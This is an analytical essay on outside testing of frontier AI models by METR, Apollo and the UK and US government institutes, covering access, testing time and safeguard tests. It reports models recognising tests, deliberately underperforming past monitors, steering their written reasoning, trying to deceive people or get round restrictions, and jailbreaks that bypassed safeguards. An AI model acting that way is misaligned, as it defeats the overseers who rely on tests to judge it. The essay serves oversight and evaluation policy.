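OpenAI gave METR, but not Apollo, access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, although Apollo's work depends on it more. OpenAI had already set up this access for METR, so no technical obstacle can explain why Apollo did not get it. When Apollo tested Astra, it had no figures for the model's immediate predecessor, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

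METR has more access to OpenAI than it did in 2023, when it had little beyond early versions of GPT-4. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions whose answers would affect its conclusions. OpenAI replied that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true and noted that it had not verified them.

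This is nearly the reverse of the seventh request, in which an outsider checks the developer's claims, because METR's conclusion depended on claims the developer had made to it in private. The answers are still useful, because a company would be taking a risk by lying to a tester in writing, and METR published a summary that a whistleblower or a later investigation could contradict. But METR passed the answers on without checking them.

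In *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024), METR asked people not to describe it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

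METR's later reports on OpenAI's models contain a similar warning. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only to protect confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions or tone as a result. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that drew on non-public information, so METR told readers not to rely on the evaluations as formal oversight. Company review is one part of a wider argument over testers' independence, which intensified when METR began working inside the companies.

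### Why an interface may not be enough

Casper and colleagues published the fullest case against relying on an interface alone in January 2024. They first argue that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The tester is least likely to guess the inputs that expose failures usual tests miss, such as those caused by a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the training data.

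Casper and colleagues point out that an interface hides how the system is put together, so if a harmful request fails, the tester can't study the filters separately from the model. The result may also be misleading if the developer knows what the tests contain, because it can train the model to give good answers on them and leave the underlying flaw in place. A developer might do this without intending to cheat, by fixing the examples that a previous tester reported.

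Testers with access to a model's internals can attack its internal state directly and look for failures that are hard to trigger with prompts. Good behaviour under such an attack is stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour under prompting, though much of the supporting research concerned image models. Access to the developer's code also saves time, because setting up further training properly can take weeks or months of trial and error, most of which testers can skip if they have the code.

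The opposing case is that testing through an interface is closer to real use. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more moderate position, treating interface access as the necessary minimum and leaving open when an auditor needs more. It also argues that interface tests carry fewer risks than deeper access, and that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice.

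That guarantee looked sounder in October 2024 than it does now. It holds for a program that responds to a test as it would to a customer, and the model in the o3 experiment did not. How much a test can show depends heavily on the claim the company wants to verify. If the company claims that a model can't do something dangerous, a skilled tester can get decent evidence through an interface, as long as the company turns off the safeguards and the model isn't deliberately underperforming. If it claims that the model won't deceive people when it thinks nobody is checking, more prompts of the same kind won't help, because the test is itself a form of checking.

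Apollo drew this conclusion in May 2026, in an article written with AVERI. It asked companies to give outside testers the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asked for activations, the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer, which might reveal that the model has recognised a test without mentioning it. If a company can suppress test awareness, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Apollo wanted outside testers to have the same tool. More generally, it proposed giving them the same access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

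Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it would get the access, and three of its staff co-wrote the Casper paper. But Anthropic's own results support the case for access. Its researchers suppressed the internal signals of test awareness and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour, so testers who can't do this probably see somewhat better behaviour than the model would show outside a test.

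Access to the chain of thought alone is also becoming less useful to testers. OpenAI measured how well its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something unrelated. On chains of thought of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. When OpenAI told it to, Astra could also underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but testers can no longer assume that a model's written reasoning would reveal deliberate underperformance.

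Evidence from activations may also be unreliable, since a probe may find no sign of deception only because it is a bad probe. Deeper access gives testers more ways to notice a problem, and a better chance that at least one works.

### Security and secrecy

The main objection to giving testers deeper access is that a model or the secrets behind it might leak. Testers are small organisations whose defences are unlikely to match those of a large AI company. METR's *Updates* describe two incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that METR used for publicly available models, and later they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the incidents show that testers have become targets.

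Casper and colleagues propose that testers work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, which would keep the model on the developer's own servers. Testers might develop their methods on a mock version of the model, to which they have complete access, and then submit the finished tests for the developer to run on the real one.

Contracts and the law could provide the remaining protection for trade secrets. Financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts, under professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules that US regulators enforce. Casper and colleagues argued that AI companies' own employees may threaten trade secrets more than auditors would, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

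They conceded that the technical part is unfinished. A company could safely share a small subset of the weights, but some outputs that look harmless might let someone reconstruct the model. They suggested letting companies object to particular requests and have someone adjudicate. They were also unsure whether, without legal backing, companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality as firmly as they hold their staff.

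These replies address theft better than secrecy. An on-site tester can't take the weights, but may learn things the company doesn't want published. METR accepts that developers need to be able to share technical details in confidence, and OpenAI required approval of METR's reports because it had shared sensitive information. Deeper access therefore tends to come with less freedom to publish. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues suggested that the auditor keep the material private and publish only a verdict, but that works only if the company can't veto the verdict.

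### Whether testers or access are in shorter supply

Another reason companies did not commission audits was that nobody was ready to do them, as an Anthropic employee argued in a 2024 online discussion. He said he knew of no third party able to audit Anthropic's safety procedures, and cited METR's statement that it was not an auditor.

METR replied that this conclusion was misleading. It admitted that it had too few people to guarantee a thorough evaluation for every leading company at short notice, but it considered the companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. It added that some useful work needs little labour, such as commenting on a company's test plans or placing one METR employee inside the company to observe. METR said that if it had a formal agreement and couldn't staff an evaluation, it would want the public to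 know that it was at fault.

Both sides had a point in 2024, when a company that offered full access might have waited months for a team to use it. The staff shortage has since become a weaker excuse, because METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Only the developer can supply access, and METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol described a question that more staff could not answer without deeper access. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get round restrictions, and METR found it reassuring that the company had caught them. If a later model produced fewer such incidents, it might be better behaved or might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional test before release could not distinguish the two, because the tester would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

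## Testing by the UK and US government institutes (2023–2026)

In 2023 the UK and the US each set up a public institute to test frontier models. Neither institute began with any legal power to see an unreleased model, and both have relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. A government might still be better placed than METR or Apollo to insist on access, since it can pass laws and is used to handling secrets.

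### What companies promised

The first promise came in June 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that it was unclear what the companies would share.

In November 2023 the UK held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI joined the session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, reports that the companies and governments present "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit and wanted it ready in time for the models due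 in 2024.

The UK government's press release described this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. The chair's statement is much weaker. It contains no promise by any company to hand over a model, and it leaves developers responsible for devising and running safety tests. It gives each government a role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", which is an awkward basis for a British institute that mostly wants to test American models.

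By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the UK institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests. The institute had already begun testing and had access to models including Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra.

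In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not letting the institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had worked on both the 2018 and 2020 reports, replied that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to companies having to satisfy a different body in every country, and said Meta dealt mainly with the US institute. Clegg's answer is consistent with the wording of the Bletchley statement. Anthropic's position was weaker because it had also made the June pledge, which was specifically about access.

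Two months later Anthropic gave the institute its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test before release. The institute shared its results with its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. The blog post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* welcomed this but argued that the access had probably been shallow. Anthropic had said that its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing were internal, and the post reasoned that the company would probably have mentioned any deeper access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The argument is only suggestive because it relies on what Anthropic left out.

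By November 2024, the UK institute had tested 16 models in a year (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). Officials said companies came forward because the institute was "world leading". Some of the 16 had probably already been released, since UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes an April 2024 exercise on publicly available models.

### The American agreements

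The US and UK governments agreed on 1 April 2024 to develop tests together, starting with a joint exercise on a public model, according to Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). The US institute still needed its own arrangements with the companies.

The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda that set up a framework for the institute to receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British partners to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

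These agreements were more useful than the Bletchley statement because they named the companies and specified access before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreements were not legally binding. A company that withheld a model from testing would have embarrassed itself but would not have broken the law.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

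The first model the two institutes tested together before release was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in October 2024. They then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. In both cases, each institute ran its own tests, and they gave the company their findings before the model came out. They published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, about four weeks after its release, and their report on o1 on 18 December, about two weeks after its release.

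The institutes tested both Sonnet and o1 on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and they also tested Sonnet's safeguards. For many tasks they ran the model as an agent until it finished or ran out of steps, using a loop like the one ARC had built for GPT-4 but inside a sealed-off environment.

A badly written prompt or a broken tool can cause an agent to fail, making the model look weaker than it is. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tried to avoid this with Sonnet by running early versions of the tests on a separate set of development tasks. Staff read through the results by hand and fixed the problems they found before running the full set.

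The institutes gave the same tasks to older models to judge whether a new model was more dangerous than what people could already use. They compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with all four of those models. The table combines the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

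| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model, November | o1 | Best older model, December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (average score) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

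Many of the differences in score are too small to mean much. On the American hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 tasks (32.5%) and the best older model solved 14 (35%). The standard error of Sonnet's score is $\sqrt{0.325 \times 0.675 / 40}$, or about 7 percentage points. o1's lead on the same challenges is more convincing than its size suggests, because o1 solved every task that any of the older models had solved and three more in cryptography.

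The two sets of results also don't fit together well. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% at improving machine-learning models in November, but in December, when it was one of four comparison models, the best of the four scored 49%. On general reasoning, none of the four scored above 47% in November, but one reached 58% in December. Unless the institutes left Sonnet out of some of the December tests, scores for the same models moved by around ten points within about a month, perhaps because staff had changed the agent software or because of chance. It is therefore risky to treat any one of these figures as a measurement of the model alone.

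#### Biology

Only the American institute published results on biology. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks, because models already did about as well as experts on textbook questions. The LAB-Bench paper also reports how well scientists with doctorates did.

Without tools, Sonnet scored well below these experts in every category tested except questions about tables in research papers. When the institute gave it bioinformatics software, it outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The tester who had connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools had a similar experience.

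The UK institute ran its own biology tests on both models and withheld the findings. Withholding them may well have been right, but outsiders can't tell whether the British results matched the American ones.

#### The limits the institutes stated

US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat the Sonnet results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and said later versions of the model might differ from the one they tested. They also expected users with more time to find better ways to use the model and defeat its safeguards.

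Some of the testers' choices bias the results in a known direction. They spent much less on running the models than a person would have cost for the same tasks, so the scores may be too low. They also deliberately tuned their agents to work well with Sonnet, to reduce the chance of missing an increase in dangerous abilities. This may exaggerate Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI models.

o1 had a different problem. The version the institutes received often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. They made no claims about any other version of o1, including the one OpenAI sold. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its own system card for o1, which OpenAI published without the institutes' results.

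### Testing safeguards

For Sonnet, the institutes tested the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities. The American team applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used an automated grader to score the answers. The British team used both public jailbreaks and ones it had developed privately.

The American team bypassed the version of the safeguards it tested in most cases, and the British team found that it could bypass the safeguards routinely. Both results matched earlier research on other companies' models. NIST warned that a developer may have other defences against misuse, so the results could not establish the model's overall risk. It also noted that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and varies between the two countries.

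Sonnet's weak safeguards were less alarming because its abilities in the riskiest areas were modest. It solved only about a third of the hacking challenges, so defeating its safeguards would not have given a criminal expert-level hacking ability. Readers need to consider the results of safeguard and capability tests together, because good safeguards matter more as a model becomes more capable.

The institutes did not publish a safeguards test for o1. UK AISI continued to work on safeguards, and its website lists a paper proposing principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The paper and the institute's Inspect software make UK AISI one of the better examples of meeting the third request, for sharing methods and tools.

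### New names and narrower missions

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

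Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to have stopped prioritising bias and discrimination, although these harms were well established and it had committed to tackling them. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute described the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier AI, and said these uses carried serious risks of their own.

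The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The joint tests partly support them, because bias was not among the four areas tested on Sonnet. But the change removed any expectation that the institute would test for bias later. The Bletchley statement had listed "societal risks" among the things governments should test for, but after February 2025 companies' claims about fairness were largely outside what the British institute would check.

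In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess AI systems from rival countries and check them for backdoors.

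Other duties were closer to promoting the industry than to testing it. CAISI was to be companies' main point of contact in the government, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure US dominance of international standards. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, emphasised that the institute's core mission would continue.

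Both readings fit the announcement. The list of security risks is close to what the institute had already tested in 2024, and the voluntary agreements remained in use. But the word "demonstrable" fits poorly with some of the dangers that worry other testers. Apollo's work on scheming concerns behaviour that models show in artificial situations and might never show elsewhere, and a centre told to stick to demonstrable risks could easily decide that such behaviour was outside its remit.

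### GPT-5.5

By April 2026, UK AISI had rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 could also complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) placed it level with or slightly behind Anthropic's Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack.

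Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, while OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. Users OpenAI had vetted could get more help through its Trusted Access programme. GPT-5.5's safeguards mattered much more than Sonnet's had in 2024, because they were the main thing stopping the public from using one of the best hacking tools available.

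UK AISI tested them and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work by its experts.

OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with external red-teamers confirmed that the final configuration, which it launched, blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. UK AISI had found that an earlier set of safeguards failed, but it could not run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the new safeguards worked.

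OpenAI's evidence deserves some weight, especially because people from outside the company took part in the campaigns. But blocking every known jailbreak shows that OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about. It doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find another. UK AISI was well placed to find out, since it had just found one in six hours and could have tried again.

Most users could not have repeated these six hours of expert work, but someone who wants to attack companies for money could spend a working day on the problem or pay a specialist to do it.

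Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release. He thought it admirable that companies let government institutes test their models, but said the testing is limited if the institutes can't check the final product and the company has no duty to listen to them. He wrote that this might have been acceptable in 2023, but that models had since become a real risk to national security. He added that nothing would stop Anthropic from releasing a model in the same way.

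Hashim also conceded that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. With these defences, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals may still lose access before finishing a long attack.

He concluded that no developer should have the final decision on a release. The GPT-5.5 case doesn't show that a government institute should have it instead. In 2024 the two institutes had expressly declined to say whether a model was fit for release, and a second round of tests that found no jailbreak would have been modest evidence at best. The case does strongly support the narrower claim that a tester who breaks a safeguard should get to test the repair before the public gets the model. ARC had been in nearly the same position with GPT-4 in 2023, when it could not examine the final version. The gap remained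 three years later, although the tester was now a government institute and the model was far more dangerous.

### Who takes part

Anthropic and OpenAI have the clearest record of cooperation. They signed the American agreements of 2024, supplied the models for both joint tests and have continued to give UK AISI early models. Anthropic gave only American organisations and UK AISI access to Mythos, according to Transformer. Central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that this put them at a disadvantage.

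Google shared Gemini Ultra early, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving UK AISI access. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, published by TIME, confirmed this and reported on a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, said that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Google DeepMind replied that it had shared the model with UK AISI. Both statements can be true if Google shared the model only after release, but by then the institute could no longer help find problems before customers used it.

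The other companies at Bletchley, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, did not supply a model for either joint test. No Chinese developer was among the companies at the session. That matters less for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's V4, because an institute can test them without permission, though only once they are released to the public.

### The American centre in 2026

In April, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, was in line to lead CAISI until the Commerce Department changed its mind. Reports then named Chris Fall, a former head of science at the Department of Energy, instead. By November the centre had no permanent leader and was on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

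In June President Trump directed his team to write voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. The White House finished them in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. It invited Anthropic to discuss the tests, and reportedly OpenAI and Google as well. The official who announced the tests gave no immediate details of how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

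Keeping a test secret can make it better, because developers can't train a model to pass it. But a framework should at least tell the public what the government is testing for and who sees the results, since this information wouldn't help anyone cheat. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI entirely on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify. That objection applies as much to unpublished government tests as to companies' own assurances.

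The White House also took closer control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre had also stopped publishing its research.

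UK AISI's access to models had always depended on the companies' goodwill, and for a time in 2026 it also depended on the US administration's. At some point before October, the administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

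### What a government tester adds, and what it lacks

The institutes' biggest advantage is probably their access to people with secret knowledge. For the o1 tests, specialists from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Someone who defends government networks for a living should have a better idea of which steps in an attack are hard than a private tester working from published cases. The published results don't separate the agencies' contributions, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much difference this expertise made.

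The UK institute also had the resources to write many of its own tests. Of its 47 hacking challenges, 32 were private, so a developer could not have trained a model on them. The American tests in 2024 relied heavily on public collections. The answers to these may end up in a model's training data, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

The institutes take no fees from the companies, but their governments still have an interest in the companies' success. On the day it renamed its institute, the UK announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services and to help the economy grow. CAISI's mission includes a duty to support American innovation. There is no evidence that either arrangement changed a test result, but a nonprofit with the same ties would have to explain them.

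Brundage and colleagues argue in their 2026 framework that auditors should be free from political as well as commercial influence. The American centre has moved away from this standard, since its staff now answer in part to the office of a president who has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. If the centre found a serious flaw in a model that the White House wanted on the market, its officials would have to report the flaw to the White House.

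The institutes' lack of legal powers has affected access, publication and release differently. UK AISI cannot compel access, so it could do nothing when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it access. Publication has been less of a problem for UK AISI, whose finding on GPT-5.5 became public although it embarrassed the company. The American centre's silence in late 2026, however, shows that a government can suppress results without a developer's help. Neither institute can stop a release. In June 2026 a US House committee drafted a bill to establish the American centre in law, under another new name (House Science Committee, 2026), and British ministers have long promised to put their institute's powers into law.

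One of the four arrangements that Brundage and colleagues outlined in 2020 was an independent auditor with government-backed powers to punish. The institutes have the government's backing and specialists, but they cannot penalize a company that refuses them access to a model or releases one whose safeguards they have just broken.

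## How much time testers get, and at what stage (2023–2026)

How much an outside test can show depends partly on how long it lasts and which version of the model it covers. A tester may have access for four weeks but spend only 30 hours testing, and the version tested may never be released to customers. UK AISI needed six hours to break one set of GPT-5.5's safeguards and was then unable to test the final configuration.

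### Testing periods by model

METR often says how long it had to test a model. It received GPT-5 four weeks before release, according to its report on the model. It had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release (METR, 2025). For o3, it said only that it did its work in "a relatively short time", in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

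The table adds other selected tests. A dash means that the figure is unclear.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Calendar time | Working time | Version tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | More than 50 experts | Several months | 10 to 40 hours for each tester the Financial Times interviewed | Early versions |
| GPT-4o, from May 2024 | More than 100 red-teamers | Early March to late June, partly after the text version's release | — | Early checkpoints to final candidates |
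| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US and UK institutes | — | — | Pre-release version |
| o1, December 2024 | US and UK institutes | — | — | Pre-release version that struggled with tools |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | — | Earlier checkpoint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK AISI | None before release | None before release | None before release |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | "Relatively short" | — | — |
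| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Four weeks | — | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | — | Six hours to find a universal jailbreak | Earlier safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | — | Final checkpoint and a version without safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | — | — |

Testing time did not decline steadily across these figures. METR had access to GPT-5 for four times as long as it had to GPT-4.5 about five months earlier. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, less time than METR had with either model, although Astra was far more capable. Comparisons between testers are rough because METR and Apollo run different tests, and the months spent on GPT-4 cover a whole campaign by dozens of people.

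Anthropic's testing periods are harder to determine. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its reports on GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 to the days those models were released. It dates the report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 30 October 2024, about four months after release, and the report on Claude 3.7 to more than five weeks after release. METR may have started testing much earlier, but customers were using both models before they could read METR's results. The gap between release and report seems to have narrowed since then. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on Claude Opus 5.5 dated 22 September 2026, the same month Anthropic released the model.

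### From months to days

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless".

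OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. That response doesn't establish how many days testers had been given. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what safety procedures OpenAI had promised or whether it had followed them.

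The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the fall in testing time. OpenAI's six months also covered its own research and revisions. And a tester working full-time for five days puts in about 40 hours, as much as the busiest GPT-4 testers the Financial Times interviewed.

Spreading those hours over months still has advantages that are not easy to get in a week. A tester can find and fix a broken test, then run it again, and the developer can repair a flaw and return the model for another attempt.

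The anonymous complaints also fit what METR had said publicly. In February 2025, after a week of testing, METR tentatively judged that GPT-4.5 posed little large-scale risk, but it said this belief came mainly from its general understanding of current models. It did not think its tests, or the results OpenAI shared, were enough to rule out every such risk.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the newspaper's story. According to TechCrunch, METR had tested it only with simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and expected more effort to produce higher scores. A rushed capability test tends to make a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

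Automation can reasonably address some of this. A computer can run hundreds of programming tasks overnight, and running them more slowly has no benefit. But METR's staff still had to read suspicious attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to decide whether the model had cheated, and people have to invent tests for dangers that no existing test covers. Outside testers also don't automatically share OpenAI's efficiency, because they may need to adapt their own software to a model they have never used.

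OpenAI gave METR four weeks with GPT-5 that August, which shows that it could give a tester longer, though there is no evidence that it did so because of the criticism. Complaints about time have continued. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

### What a clean result is worth

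Here is an invented example. A model has one serious flaw, which takes 40 expert-hours to find on average, and testers are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they find it within $t$ hours is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/40}$$

| Expert-hours | Chance of finding the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 39% |
| 40 | 63% |
| 120 | 95% |
| 200 | 99% |

After 20 hours, testers have probably not found what they are looking for. Even searching for the average time needed to find it gives only a 63% chance of success, because a few very long searches raise the average.

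Testers don't know whether the flaw exists. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that it does. The chance of finding nothing in 20 hours is 61% if the flaw exists and 100% if it doesn't. Finding nothing in 20 hours should therefore lower their estimate from 50% to $0.61/(0.61 + 1)$, or about 38%. Finding nothing in 200 hours would lower it to below 1%.

Twenty hours of testing without finding a flaw does support a narrower claim. Testers can be fairly confident that there is no flaw that takes less than about 7 hours to find on average, because they would have had at least a 95% chance of finding it. With 200 hours of testing, that limit rises to about 67 hours. A company that reports a clean test could reasonably say which flaws the test was long enough to find, but readers need the number of working hours to check.

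The assumption of a constant rate fails in several ways. Testers need time to set up their software and learn how the model behaves. If this takes the first 10 hours, a 20-hour test has only a 22% chance of finding the flaw. The rate may then rise as they learn, or fall once they have used up their good ideas. Ten people working for two hours each are also a poor substitute for one person working for 20, because all ten have to learn the system and may try the same obvious attacks.

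More seriously, the rate may be zero. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the flaw depends on a trick the team would never think of. The team would then have just under a 50% chance of finding it in 200 hours, and hardly more in 2,000. Automation has the same limit, because a program that repeats familiar attacks can do a month's work overnight without ever running the one that would expose the flaw. For such flaws, bringing in a different kind of tester or giving the existing one deeper access is better than extending the deadline.

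### Early checkpoints and final ones

OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that it gave testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. For both models, the test results are partly predictions of how the released version will behave, and any later change to the safeguards can introduce a weakness that the checkpoint didn't have.

Testers who get the final checkpoint don't have to predict its behavior from an earlier version, but any serious finding at that stage could delay the launch. The company may also have to repeat expensive work to fix a problem that began in training.

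Testing both earlier and final checkpoints is better than testing only one. For GPT-5.5, Apollo Research tested what it called a "representative final checkpoint" and compared it with earlier checkpoints and older models. This kind of comparison can show whether late training changed the model's behaviour. But testers need the final safeguards in place to learn what a customer can get the product to do, so some testing has to happen close to release.

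UK AISI proposes timing tests by changes in risk instead of setting a single date. It would test a model when its general abilities pass those of the best existing model, even if that happens during training. It would test again after release if the company added tools such as web search or let customers train the model further. Advances elsewhere could also prompt a test, such as newly published agent software that makes an old model much more capable.

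### Testing before internal use

In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that companies were treating AI too much like an ordinary product. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because most of the danger comes from people driving it. But a powerful AI model can harm people while it is still on the company's servers, even if they have never used it.

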